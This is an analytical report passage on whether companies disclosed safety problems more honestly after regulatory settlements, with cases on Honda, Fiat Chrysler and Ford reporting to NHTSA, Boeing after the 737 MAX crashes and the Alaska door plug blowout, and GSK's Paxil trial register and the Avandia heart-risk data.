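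Three years later Honda disclosed that it had left out 1,729 death and injury claims, and in January 2015 it agreed to pay $70 million. The audit attributed the omissions to staff who had left fields on a form empty or entered the wrong codes. Those errors may well have caused the first omissions, but Honda had known since the NHTSA employees' question that some claims were missing, and it could have searched its claims files then if it had wanted to report them. By the time it searched them, Takata's airbags had become a national scandal and Congress was asking questions.

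Safety Research & Strategies puts much of the blame on NHTSA, arguing that Honda might have corrected its reports much sooner under a stricter regulator. The half a dozen missing claims visible in one spreadsheet, which a clerk could have followed up by letter, were among more than 1,700 missing in total. Honda was still responsible for its reports, but the episode shows that a reporting duty achieves little when nobody compares the reports with other records.

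### Fiat Chrysler's second admission

Fiat Chrysler's American company, FCA US, faced scrutiny over 23 recalls covering about 11 million vehicles. After a public hearing in July 2015, it admitted that it had been too slow to provide a working repair in three of them and had missed various reporting deadlines (FCA US, 2015). It accepted a $105 million consent order, made up of $70 million in cash, $20 million for getting more owners to bring in their recalled cars, and $15 million due only if the company broke the terms. Canadian Manufacturing's *Fiat Chrysler hit with record US$105M fine for recall failings* reported that an independent monitor would supervise the order for three years, and that NHTSA could extend it for a fourth.

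In September 2015, Fiat Chrysler told NHTSA that it had also failed to submit death and injury reports, which NHTSA called a "significant failure" (Fortune, 2015). The company disclosed this second offence soon after its punishment for the first, but the disclosure is weaker evidence that the settlement made it more honest because NHTSA had found the problem first. Automotive Fleet reported that the regulator had told the company in late July about apparent discrepancies in its early-warning reports.

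Honda's penalty may also have played a part, though it seems to have affected NHTSA more than Fiat Chrysler. When Honda was fined $70 million over missing claims in January 2015, any carmaker could have checked its own system that month. FCA US made its admission eight months later, after NHTSA had come to it. The regulator had been embarrassed over both GM and Takata and was now comparing records.

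In the second settlement, in December, FCA US admitted that its reporting violations were significant and went back to 2003, when the reporting duty began. Its software did not detect when staff received or updated reportable information, and nobody had added the company's new brands to the system. The missing data covered complaints, warranty claims and field reports as well as deaths and injuries. FCA US agreed to pay another $70 million, bringing its penalties to $175 million. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Fiat Chrysler to pay $70 million fine to U.S. government* (2015), $140 million of that was in cash and the rest depended on the company's conduct.

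NHTSA attached conditions that made it hard for FCA US to withhold information a third time. The company had 180 days to supply the missing death and injury reports and 240 days to supply everything else. An outside auditor was already reviewing its reporting system, and the company had to submit the findings for publication without claiming that any part was privileged or a business secret. The monitor's job now included checking the early-warning reports.

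In return, NHTSA gave up the right to fine FCA US for any other early-warning violation up to the date of the agreement, including those that the late reports would reveal. If each newly found claim had brought another fine, the company would have had a reason to find as few as possible. Because the fixed sum covered them all, reporting another missing claim added no penalty, while an omission that the auditor or monitor discovered could cost the company a great deal.

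FCA US blamed software for almost all of this, as Honda had blamed data entry. Either explanation could be true without anyone intending to conceal anything, but intent hardly matters under a definition that ignores motive. Software that drops death claims for 12 years suggests that no one at the company was checking whether the numbers made sense. A company can keep its reported numbers low by neglecting its reporting system, just as it can by choosing not to test its products.

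### Ford's cameras and the 2024 order

Ford was penalized over a rear-view camera that it began fitting in October 2019. Pins in the camera's connector could bend when workers plugged in the wires, which could make the camera fail. NHTSA contacted Ford in July 2020 about complaints the agency was receiving, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *NHTSA Fines Ford $165M, Orders Overhaul of its Process for Issuing Recalls*. A month later Ford showed NHTSA data with high failure rates on several 2020 models, and in September it recalled about 620,000 vehicles.

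About a year later, NHTSA began examining whether Ford had acted quickly enough. It concluded that Ford had recalled the cars too late, given inaccurate or incomplete information and failed to file required quarterly reports on other recalls. Ford disputed this, but in November 2024 it accepted a consent order with a $165 million penalty, the second largest in NHTSA's history, without admitting liability. Only $65 million was due at once. NHTSA deferred $55 million and required Ford to spend the other $45 million on improvements.

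The improvements concentrated on what Ford knew and who could see it. Ford had to:

- review every recall of the previous three years and, if it had left out affected vehicles, file a new recall within five business days;
- give NHTSA a monthly list of the safety issues it was evaluating and meet the agency every quarter to discuss them;
- build a system that collects all the documents relevant to a safety investigation, for its own staff and for NHTSA's inquiries;
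- accept an outside reviewer to assess whether it complied with the order and the law.

Transport Topics' *Ford Hit With $165 Million Penalty on Recall Failure* reported that NHTSA would choose the reviewer. The order runs for three years, and NHTSA may add a fourth. The systematic review of past recalls was a stronger demand than the monthly list, which GM had also given NHTSA in 2014, because it made Ford search for its own mistakes.

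### A record number of recalls

Ford issued 153 recalls in 2025, almost double the previous record of 77, which GM set in 2014 by NHTSA's count. The table combines Automotive Dive's figures for 2024 with later ones from Kalmowitz (2026), *Ford's Many Recalls Are Leading To Months-Long Waits For Dealer Repairs*.

| Period | Ford recalls | Vehicles | Average per recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, to mid-November | 62 | over 4 million | about 65,000 |
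| 2025 | 153 | 12,958,128 | about 85,000 |
| 2026, to 24 September | 75 | 14,037,387 | about 187,000 |

In 2025, Stellantis, which Fiat Chrysler became after a merger, issued 53 recalls and GM issued 27, as Noble reported in *Ford had a record-breaking recall year*. Ford will probably issue fewer recalls in 2026 than in 2025, but by late September it had already recalled more vehicles than in all of the previous year.

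In July 2025, Ford's chief operating officer attributed the increase in recalls to a strategy of finding and fixing faults quickly (Galhotra, 2025, *Ford Update on Quality and Recalls*). He wrote that Ford had more than doubled its team of safety and technical experts in two years and was testing critical parts such as brakes and steering until they failed. He added that Ford was applying its new standards to older cars and finding faults that no one had reported.

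About 40 of the 2025 recalls repeated earlier ones because a software repair had not worked. The service tool that Ford's dealers use to install such repairs could record an update as successful when the car still had the wrong software. According to Ford's *Chronology of Defect / Noncompliance Determination* (2025) for one of these recalls, staff in the quality office had asked for an audit of past repairs, and on 26 November 2024 the problem reached the group that reviews critical concerns. Ford told NHTSA on 19 December, while still working out how many cars had the fault. It finished auditing the earlier recall on 27 February 2025 and approved a new one on 7 March.

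The audit found the correct software in 98.2 per cent of the cars repaired under that recall. According to Ford's chronology (2025), the shares were 94.1 and 86.1 per cent in two other recalls, so in the worst case about one "repaired" car in seven still had the original defect. Ford knew of no accidents or injuries in any of these recalls.

### Worse cars, more honest reporting or a cleared backlog

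A record number of recalls could mean that Ford builds worse cars, that it now reports faults it would once have kept quiet, or that it is working through a backlog of old problems. All three seem partly true, to different degrees.

Poor engineering explains why Ford has so many faults to report, but not why the number of recalls jumped. Ford had already led the industry in recalls in 2022 and 2023, before the order, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Dubious Record* (2025). The Miami Herald's *Ford recalls in past year outpaced auto industry combined, study says* reports that about 90 per cent of Ford's recalls in the year to spring 2026 involved cars from the 2015 to 2022 model years. Nearly all of those cars were on the road by 2024, so their designs did not get worse in 2025. Some faults appear only as cars age, but that would make recalls rise gradually.

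Ford says its newer cars are better, and some outside evidence supports this. Its brand rose from 22nd to 11th in *Consumer Reports*' reliability ranking, and its warranty costs fell by $500 million in 2025. But it still scored below average in J.D. Power's surveys of new and three-year-old cars. Karl Brauer, an analyst at the car search site iSeeCars, told the *Miami Herald* that it will take at least five more years to know how good the latest models are.

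Repeat recalls are the clearest example of a backlog, but Ford would have broken GM's record in 2025 even without them. By July it had issued 33 repeats and 56 other recalls, by Kelley Blue Book's count. Over the rest of the year it added only about seven more repeats but more than 50 others, which brought the total without repeats to about 110. The number of Ford's recalls has fallen in 2026, as GM's did once it had cleared its old faults, which fits a backlog. But the number of vehicles recalled has not fallen, so either Ford still has large old problems to work through or it is finding new ones on a larger scale.

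Ford has become more honest if it now reports faults that it would not have reported before, and the software repairs are the best evidence that it does. Owners and dealers believed that the cars were fixed, and an outsider would have had great difficulty discovering that some were not, because the proof was in Ford's own service records. Ford also told NHTSA 23 days after the problem reached its review group, before it knew the number of cars, whereas GM had waited for a complete explanation and enough spare parts. Many Ford owners now wait months for a repair because suppliers cannot make the parts fast enough, which is a drawback of announcing a fault before the remedy is ready.

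Ford was under pressure to act on the failed repairs. They reached its review group 13 days after it signed the consent order, which required it to review three years of past recalls and had an outside reviewer check that it did. Ford's chronologies credit its quality office and do not mention the order, but Kelley Blue Book says the order led to the audit. Staff in the quality office might have asked for the audit anyway. Once the order was in force, though, someone else was much more likely to find the failed repairs than an ordinary hidden fault, and the penalty for concealing them had grown.

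Sam Fiorani, an analyst at AutoForecast Solutions, suggested to Noble that Ford might be disclosing all its problems while other carmakers hide theirs. This is possible, and it would make the most honest company look like the worst, but Ford's record makes it harder to believe. An iSeeCars study of recalls from 1985 to 2016 found that Ford was the least proactive carmaker. It is more plausible that Ford had many latent faults, started looking for them and, with a regulator watching, reported what it found.

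### Who could check the files

The three companies differed most in how well outsiders could check their reports against what they knew internally. Japan's transport ministry could inspect Mitsubishi, but its inspectors saw only the complaints that staff chose to show them, and they accepted the company's own fuel economy measurements. Each scandal became public only through a tip, a police investigation or a separate set of tests. The ethics committee that Mitsubishi set up in 2004 had outside members, but it advised the board and did not uncover the false test data.

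Other differences could account for some of the contrast. Fiat Chrysler and Ford faced penalties of $175 million and $165 million, while Mitsubishi's fines in 2000 and 2004 were trivial, and regulators in Japan and the United States work differently. Honda and Fiat Chrysler make a closer comparison, because they broke the same rule, answered to the same agency and gave similar excuses. After NHTSA staff asked Honda about a gap in its reports and then dropped the matter, Honda knowingly left the gap uncorrected for about three years. Fiat Chrysler, which had just agreed to accept a monitor, confirmed its gap about two months after NHTSA raised it, and by December it had admitted that the gap went back to 2003.

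Fiat Chrysler's outside monitor supervised recalls and safety reports, but not emissions. In 2022 FCA US pleaded guilty to deceiving regulators and customers about the emissions of diesel Jeeps and pickup trucks from the 2014 to 2016 model years.

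## Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing's settlement with prosecutors after two 737 MAX crashes focused on what the company told its regulators. Like Fiat Chrysler's settlement, it left part of the company largely unmonitored. The next serious failure began in a factory, where workers removed a panel without recording it.

### What Boeing kept from the FAA

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a rival's more fuel-efficient aircraft. The MAX's larger engines tended to make the nose rise in one tight, high-speed turn that pilots perform in certification tests but not on ordinary flights. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by adjusting the horizontal tail.

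One group at the FAA decided whether the 737 MAX was airworthy, and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the previous 737 would need. Boeing wanted no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot can finish on a tablet in a few hours, because the more demanding "Level D" takes place in a full-flight simulator and costs airlines far more. Boeing put its saving from avoiding simulator training at $243.6 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), whose statement of facts Boeing accepted as true.

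In June 2015 Boeing told the training group that MCAS could operate only during a high-speed turn, at about 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound. Boeing later extended the range down to 0.2, which covers takeoff and landing. It told the airworthiness group about the change but did not tell the training group, which provisionally chose Level B in August 2016.

That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX saw MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)," he wrote to a colleague, who replied that it was not a lie because no one had told them. The colleague was right about their earlier statements, but from then on both men knew that MCAS could operate at low speed. A week later the chief technical pilot's team asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its draft training report, and in January 2017 he reminded the FAA to do so. The FAA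 published the report in July without mentioning MCAS, so airlines' manuals left it out too.

In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA then learned what MCAS could do, but the second Boeing pilot told the agency that he had not known about the system's wider range. Because he hid how long Boeing's staff had known, Boeing gave the FAA a misleading presentation. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. MCAS had activated on both flights, and the United States grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash.

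### What the 2021 agreement required

Prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States, but deferred prosecution for three years. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a criminal fine. The fine was the lowest in the range suggested by sentencing guidelines and equalled the amount Boeing had saved on simulator training. Another $500 million went to the families of the dead and $1.77 billion to airlines, minus what Boeing had already paid the airlines. Prosecutors gave Boeing no credit for reporting itself, because it had not done so, and only partial credit for cooperating, because it had frustrated their investigation for the first six months.

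Boeing had to run a compliance programme that would prevent and detect fraud "throughout its operations". It had to report on the programme to prosecutors at least every three months, and promptly pass on any evidence or allegation that an employee had defrauded a regulator or an airline. When the agreement expired, the chief executive and chief financial officer had to certify that Boeing had met this duty to disclose.

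The prosecutors did not appoint a monitor, although GM had received one. They reasoned that the deception was not widespread, that senior managers had not helped with it, and that other Boeing staff had told the airworthiness group the truth. They also gave weight to changes Boeing had already made. It had created a board safety committee, made all its engineers report to the chief engineer, and written rules for how its technical pilots communicate with the FAA.

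The victims' families thought this account of the offence was much too narrow. In a court filing, the *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024), they added to the official facts in red.

### A door plug without a record

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after the plane took off from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where an exit door could go. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were already missing. The plug had gradually moved upward on earlier flights until it came out.

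Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug on 18 September 2023 for a rivet repair, and someone closed it the next day. Boeing's procedures reserved that job for particular technicians, none of whom was at work at the time, according to NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). Nobody filled in the form that Boeing requires when workers remove an installed part.

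According to the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), that form documents the work and also starts the refitting and reinspection of the part. Boeing does not certify the aircraft to the FAA as airworthy until both are complete. Without a form, Boeing's computers showed no remaining work. No inspector checked the plug, and the employee who certified the aircraft had no sign that anything was wrong.

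Boeing probably did not conceal the missing bolts, because nobody who dealt with the FAA seems to have known about them. The worker who closed the door plug may have known, but Michigan Public (2025) reported that investigators still could not identify that worker 17 months after the accident.

Boeing knew that its workers often failed to record removals. According to the Department of Justice, it received numerous internal reports about this during the three years of the agreement. The FAA also knew, having taken numerous formal and informal actions against Boeing over removals since 2019, but neither fixed this dangerous weakness. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* lists the FAA's ineffective enforcement as a contributing cause of the accident.

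### Trouble with the accident investigators

The NTSB relies on manufacturers to help it establish the facts, and two days after the blowout Boeing signed an agreement to help. In early March 2024 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained to a Senate committee that Boeing had still not named the workers on its door team. Boeing then supplied a full list and said that investigators had only recently asked for it.

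A week later Homendy wrote to the committee that Boeing could not find any records of the door plug work and that the factory's security video no longer existed. UPI (2024) reported that Boeing said it keeps such footage for only 30 days. The dates support this explanation, since footage from 19 September would have been overwritten around 19 October, 11 weeks before the blowout. Boeing's delay in providing the names is harder to excuse, because it knew what the investigators were looking for and could have offered the list in January.

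In June 2024 Elizabeth Lund, Boeing's head of quality for commercial aircraft, told reporters about the door plug investigation without the NTSB's consent. The NTSB (2024) wrote to Boeing's chief executive that she had speculated about possible causes and released non-public information. The letter was Boeing's second warning that year. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information its investigators were gathering, barred the company from questioning witnesses at an August hearing, and informed the Justice Department.

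The NTSB also wrote that some of what Lund told reporters was either inaccurate or unknown to its investigators. If Boeing gave reporters facts that it had not given the NTSB, it was using its openness with the press to shape the story of the accident while leaving the official inquiry short of information. The NTSB also objected that Boeing had portrayed the investigation as a search for the individual responsible, when the aim was to find the cause. Blaming one unknown worker would have suited Boeing better than the NTSB's eventual finding that Boeing had failed to train, guide and oversee its workers properly.

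### Signs that Boeing had become more open

In April 2024 Boeing told prosecutors about false records at its factory in Charleston, South Carolina, which makes the 787. Mechanics and inspectors there stamp each step to confirm that they have completed it as required, and some had stamped steps that were not complete. That month Boeing also told the FAA that inspection records on some 787s might be false, and the FAA opened an investigation. Boeing said it learned of the problem when an employee noticed something irregular and told a manager.

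Boeing's disclosure of the false stamps is the best evidence that it had become more honest. An outsider could hardly have found them, because the records looked complete, and Boeing must have expected the disclosure to hurt it. About a month later, prosecutors declared that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, citing the false stamps among their reasons.

Boeing was under heavy pressure to disclose the problem, though. The prosecutors had until July to decide whether Boeing had kept the agreement, and deliberately giving them incomplete information would have been a breach. The employee who raised the problem could also have gone to the FAA or the press. As with Ford's failed software repairs, it is impossible to say whether Boeing would have reported the problem without this pressure.

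The prosecutors' use of the disclosure might also discourage future disclosures. They did not punish Boeing for coming forward, since their case rested on weaknesses across its factories, but a company's lawyers could easily conclude that they did.

Boeing also pointed to a sharp rise in reports from its own employees in the months after the blowout. Boeing received and counted these reports itself. As with reports to a regulator, a higher count proves little by itself, especially just after a frightening accident, when managers may have asked everyone for concerns. It also doesn't show how many reports Boeing acted on or passed to the FAA. The share of reports that led to a repair, and the time each repair took, would be better evidence.

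Some employees at both Boeing and Mitsubishi were willing to report problems in the past, but managers did too little in response, which is a reason for caution. During the three years of the agreement, Boeing's internal channels received hundreds of reports about improper stamping, according to the Department of Justice. Its compliance office recognised the risk and responded with training and messages to staff, but did not properly test whether they worked, and the problem continued. Mitsubishi likewise failed to pursue warnings about its fuel-economy tests that it had collected in a staff survey.

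Boeing's safety management system had a similar weakness. Under such a system, a company looks for hazards before they cause accidents, judges how serious they are, adopts controls and checks the results. Boeing adopted its system voluntarily, without formal FAA oversight. Between 2021 and 2023, its assessments identified a hazard in "out-of-sequence" work, meaning jobs that workers return to after the aircraft has moved down the production line. The assessors warned that this could lead Boeing to deliver aircraft that were not airworthy. Prosecutors found that senior executives nevertheless prioritized moving aircraft through the factories over reducing this work. The NTSB judged that the system was inadequate during the two years before the blowout.

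### Fear of speaking up

An expert panel that Congress ordered after the MAX crashes reported on Boeing's safety culture in February 2024. It found that senior managers and other employees saw that culture differently, and that some employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation. One reason was that the managers who evaluated an employee's performance could also investigate that employee's complaint.

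In April 2024 Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, told a Senate subcommittee that managers had threatened him and moved him to another programme after he raised concerns about gaps between sections of the 787's fuselage. Boeing defended the aircraft's safety and said that it prohibits retaliation. One engineer's testimony cannot establish how common retaliation was, but the panel had earlier described a structure that made retaliation easy.

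The panel reviewed a period that ended before Boeing made most of its changes after the blowout. Kelly Ortberg became chief executive in August 2024, and by June 2025 Homendy credited him with many safety improvements but said Boeing had more to do, according to OPB (2025), Oregon's public broadcaster. The NTSB then asked the FAA to convene another independent panel on Boeing's safety culture. No outside review on that scale has yet tested whether employees are less afraid.

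### Breach, rejected plea and dismissal

On 14 May 2024 the Justice Department notified the court that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. It said Boeing had never properly extended its anti-fraud programme to its factories, although the agreement covered all its operations, but it did not accuse Boeing of deceiving the FAA about another design. In July Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor, in Texas, rejected the deal in December, partly because he thought diversity policies at Boeing and in the government might make race a factor in choosing the monitor (OPB, 2025). He later set a trial date, but in May 2025 the department signed a non-prosecution agreement instead.

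| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea, rejected by the judge | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge | Deferred for three years | Guilty plea to a felony | Dismissed; prosecutors can bring it again if Boeing breaks the terms |
| Outside check | None; Boeing reported on itself | Independent monitor for three years | Independent consultant, engaged by Boeing, for two years |
| Minimum spending on compliance, quality and safety | None | $455 million | $455 million |

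Under the 2025 agreement, Boeing paid a second $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million for the victims' families. The two fines totalled $487.2 million, the legal maximum for the offence, so a trial could not have led to a larger fine, although it could have led to a conviction.

The department argued that a trial might also end with a jury sparing Boeing further punishment, as Fortune (2025) reported. That risk was real, because a Texas jury had acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. Boeing had also not accepted the prosecutors' finding of breach and could have contested it in court. The department added that Boeing had made "meaningful improvements" and that the FAA had watched it more closely since the blowout.

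O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He found that the department had not acted in bad faith and had given adequate reasons.

### The families' objections

Some of the victims' families wanted a trial and had reason to distrust the Justice Department. In February 2020 the department told a relative's representative that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, although it was. It later apologised for what it called an internal miscommunication. It also negotiated the 2021 agreement without consulting the families. In 2023 Judge O'Connor ruled that the department had violated their right to be consulted, through a legal error rather than bad faith, but that he had no power to change the agreement.

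The families next complained that the department had misled them before the 2025 agreement. They said prosecutors had let them believe the judge would rule on dismissal before the agreement took effect, and had wrongly assured them that the charge could return if Boeing broke the terms. They also argued that the dismissal was against the public interest. Some families did not oppose the deal.

A federal appeals court rejected the families' petitions on 31 March 2026. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) held that the Justice Department had consulted the families properly in 2025 and that prosecutors could revive the charge. The court said it had no jurisdiction to review whether the dismissal served the public interest. It also refused to consider the 2021 agreement, because it had stopped binding anyone once Boeing broke it.

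Under that last ruling, the families can no longer challenge the first agreement because Boeing breached it. The same court had told them in 2023 that their challenge came too early. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, their lawyer complained that the court was now telling them it was too late. Chiem's *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* (2026) reports that the families asked the full court to reconsider, calling the ruling a loophole for corporate defendants. The court declined in May, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

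*Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reports that payments from the $444.5 million fund were about to begin in September 2026. Each of the 346 estates receives an equal share, about $1.28 million.

### Why the prosecution did not fix the factory's records

In the MAX case, two pilots withheld a fact that the FAA needed. The remedies suited that offence. Boeing trained staff to be open with regulators, controlled who communicated with them, and supervised its technical pilots more closely. None of this would have helped at Renton, where the employee who certified the Alaska aircraft could have honestly signed a false statement because the records behind it were missing an entry.

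Only changes in the factory could have produced that entry. The NTSB recommended that Boeing give workers clear guidance on when a removal needs a record, repeat the training regularly, and define what a worker must master to be fully qualified. Boeing's compliance office had little part in these production matters. It did not help assess out-of-sequence work, and prosecutors found that it was not involved enough in correcting the failures to record removals.

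The prosecutors' agreement with Boeing concerned fraud, and leaving out bolts is not fraud, so they could connect the factory's failures to the agreement only indirectly. They reasoned that Boeing certifies every aircraft to the FAA, that each certificate depends on the build records, and that false or missing records could therefore make the certificates false statements to a regulator. The argument is sound, but they made it only after the blowout. In 2021 they had told Boeing to focus the review of its controls on its dealings with regulators and airlines, and they had no monitor who might have asked how the factories produced the records.

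The FAA had the power to act directly and tried to use it in 2021. Its *Boeing Settlement Agreement* (2021) required Boeing to tighten how it identified, tracked and documented defective parts, including those from suppliers. But workers removed the door plug, which was not defective, to reach rivets that needed repair, and a separate Boeing instruction governed removals.

The 2025 agreement is meant to close this gap by requiring Boeing to integrate its compliance programme with its safety and quality programmes. It runs for two years from its signing or the consultant's appointment, whichever is later, so it is due to end no earlier than late May 2027. Boeing's chief executive and chief compliance officer must then certify that the company has met its compliance obligations, and they could be prosecuted if they knowingly make a false certification.

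## GSK after Paxil and Avandia, and Novartis after Diovan

The evidence that a scandal made a company more open is stronger for the British drug company GSK than for Boeing or the carmakers. New York State sued GSK in 2004 over unpublished trials of its antidepressant Paxil, and GSK settled by agreeing to put its trial results on a public website. In 2007, outside researchers used that website to link Avandia, one of GSK's best-selling drugs, to heart attacks. But in 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to leaving Avandia safety data out of its reports to the FDA, which it had continued to do for about three years after the website opened.

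Novartis had its own research scandal in Japan, over the blood pressure drug Diovan. In 2019 one of its units learned that data on a new gene therapy had been manipulated, and told the FDA only after the agency had approved the treatment.

### The Paxil settlement

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, which later merged with Glaxo Wellcome to form GSK, tested Paxil in teenagers with depression. A 2001 journal article on one of these trials, Study 329, called the drug "generally well tolerated and effective". But the trial had failed to show that Paxil worked in this age group, as had two others whose data GSK did not make available, according to the US Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*. The FDA never approved Paxil for patients under 18, but doctors could still prescribe it to them.

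New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud in June 2004. *New standard of disclosure set* (Kondro, 2004) reported that his evidence included a leaked internal memo indicating that the company had withheld unfavourable results. GSK disputed the charge, and a spokeswoman told CBS News that the company had already released the data through posters, letters to doctors and meetings, and was settling to avoid a long and expensive lawsuit.

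The consent order of 26 August 2004 was unusually specific. The Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure, Will Post Past Study Results*, from a drug industry newsletter, lists its main terms. GSK had to:

- post summaries of all trials completed since late December 2000 by the end of 2005, along with any older ones likely to affect a doctor's judgment;
- post results for drugs already on sale within ten months of a trial's completion, and results for new drugs within ten months of their launch;
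- advertise the register in seven medical journals.

Kondro adds that the summaries had to cover side effects, changes of method during a trial and early terminations, and that GSK had to maintain the register for ten years. The company also paid $2.5 million, less than a twentieth of what Paxil earned in 2002 from its use in children and adolescents with mood disorders.

GSK might have set up a register without the lawsuit. It announced one 16 days after Spitzer sued, but said it had been considering the idea for months, according to The Pink Sheet's *GSK U.S. Clinical Trial Registry Will Publicize Studies For Marketed Products* (2004). Glaxo Wellcome had started a similar register in 1998, for health care providers only. But the order stopped GSK from narrowing or closing the register once the results became awkward.

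### What outsiders found in the register

GSK planned to begin posting its clinical trial results online with those of 65 Avandia trials, according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*. The FDA had approved Avandia (rosiglitazone) in 1999 because it lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes, although the early trials were too small to show how it affected the heart.

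Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, asked GSK for the records of individual patients. The company said it would share them only if its own staff did the analysis, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010). Nissen refused and worked from public summaries instead.

Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, screened 116 trials and kept 42 that lasted more than 24 weeks, had a randomised comparison group, and recorded at least one heart attack or cardiovascular death. They found 35 of the 42 through GSK's register, and 26 of those had never appeared in a journal. Without the register, they would have had at most 16 trials.

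The 15,560 patients on Avandia had 86 heart attacks, and the 12,283 in the comparison groups had 72. Because the trials were very different, Nissen and Wolski compared the groups within each trial and then combined the results. One long trial, which produced many of the heart attacks, had about twice as many patients in its comparison groups as on Avandia, which makes Avandia look slightly safer in the raw totals. In the combined results, the odds of a heart attack were 43 per cent higher on Avandia (odds ratio 1.43, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98), so the true increase could have been trivial, or the odds could have nearly doubled. There were 39 cardiovascular deaths on Avandia and 22 in the comparison groups, for an odds ratio of 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74).

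They acknowledged that few of the trials were designed to study effects on the heart, that the events were rare, and that without patient records they could not tell when each heart attack had happened. They wrote that GSK's summaries were not enough for a robust assessment, and asked the company to give its full data to an academic centre.

GSK already had similar results. Its 2005 pooled analysis had found a 29 per cent higher risk of reduced blood flow to the heart, and its 2006 analysis a 31 per cent higher risk. It sent the second analysis to the FDA in August 2006 and had posted it online by June 2007, but Avandia's American label carried no warning about heart attacks until November 2007.

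GSK's public response is harder to defend. On 3 May 2007 a GSK consultant who was reviewing Nissen's paper for the *New England Journal of Medicine* faxed the confidential draft to the company. The next day a GSK statistician concluded there was no statistical reason to disregard it. On 8 May GSK's head of research told colleagues that the FDA, Nissen and GSK had all come to "comparable conclusions" about the risk. When the journal published the paper on 21 May, GSK announced that it strongly disagreed. GSK was entitled to point out the paper's weaknesses, but it cast doubt on a result that its own experts had just found sound. In *GlaxoSmithKline responds to US Senate Committee on Finance report on Avandia*, the company rejected the Senate staff's account, including the allegation that it had concealed safety information.

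### How the evidence on Avandia changed

Later studies weakened the evidence linking Avandia to heart attacks. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, showed that the 2007 result depended on choices of method, such as whether to include trials in which nobody had a heart attack. With some reasonable choices, the increase in heart attacks was not statistically significant.

The final results of RECORD, GSK's own large trial, came out in 2009. The trial followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years. Avandia did about as well as older drugs on the main measure, hospital admission or death from cardiovascular causes, but there were too few heart attacks to settle whether it raised the risk of them, according to the review *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*. Another weakness was that patients and doctors knew who was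 taking which drug. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* describes how the FDA asked for an independent re-evaluation by the Duke Clinical Research Institute, which confirmed the original findings. The FDA had restricted Avandia's use in 2010 and lifted the restrictions in 2013.

Nissen and Wolski repeated their analysis with more trials in *Rosiglitazone Revisited* (2010) and again found more heart attacks on Avandia, but no clear increase in cardiovascular deaths. The most thorough re-examination, *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020), used patient records that GSK had by then agreed to share.

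| Analysis | Data | Heart attack risk relative to comparison groups | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski's first, 2007 | Summaries of 42 trials | 1.43 | 1.03 to 1.98 |
| RECORD, 2009 | One trial, 4,447 patients | 1.14 | 0.80 to 1.63 |
| Nissen and Wolski's update, 2010 | Summaries of 56 trials | 1.28 | 1.02 to 1.63 |
| Wallach and colleagues, 2020 | Patient records from 33 trials | 1.17 | 0.92 to 1.51 |
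| Wallach and colleagues, 2020 | The same records, plus summaries of 103 other trials | 1.09 | 0.88 to 1.35 |

Every estimate is above 1, but the estimates shrink as the data improve, and the 2020 figures are compatible with no extra heart attacks. The evidence is stronger for heart failure, the odds of which were 54 per cent higher on Avandia in the patient records.

The lower estimates do not excuse GSK's conduct in 2007. A company has to report a credible warning when it gets one, because collecting the evidence to confirm or dismiss it may take years.

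The patient records also revealed a limit of the register. Wallach and colleagues compared the records with GSK's published summaries for 29 trials, and in 26 of those trials the records contained more heart attacks. Different definitions may account for some of the gap, but nobody reading the summaries could have known about it.

### The guilty plea

In July 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to three criminal charges and agreed to pay $3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, then the largest health care fraud settlement in American history. Two of the charges concerned the promotion of Paxil and another antidepressant, Wellbutrin, for unapproved uses. The third was for failing to report Avandia data to the FDA, and GSK paid a $242.6 million fine for it.

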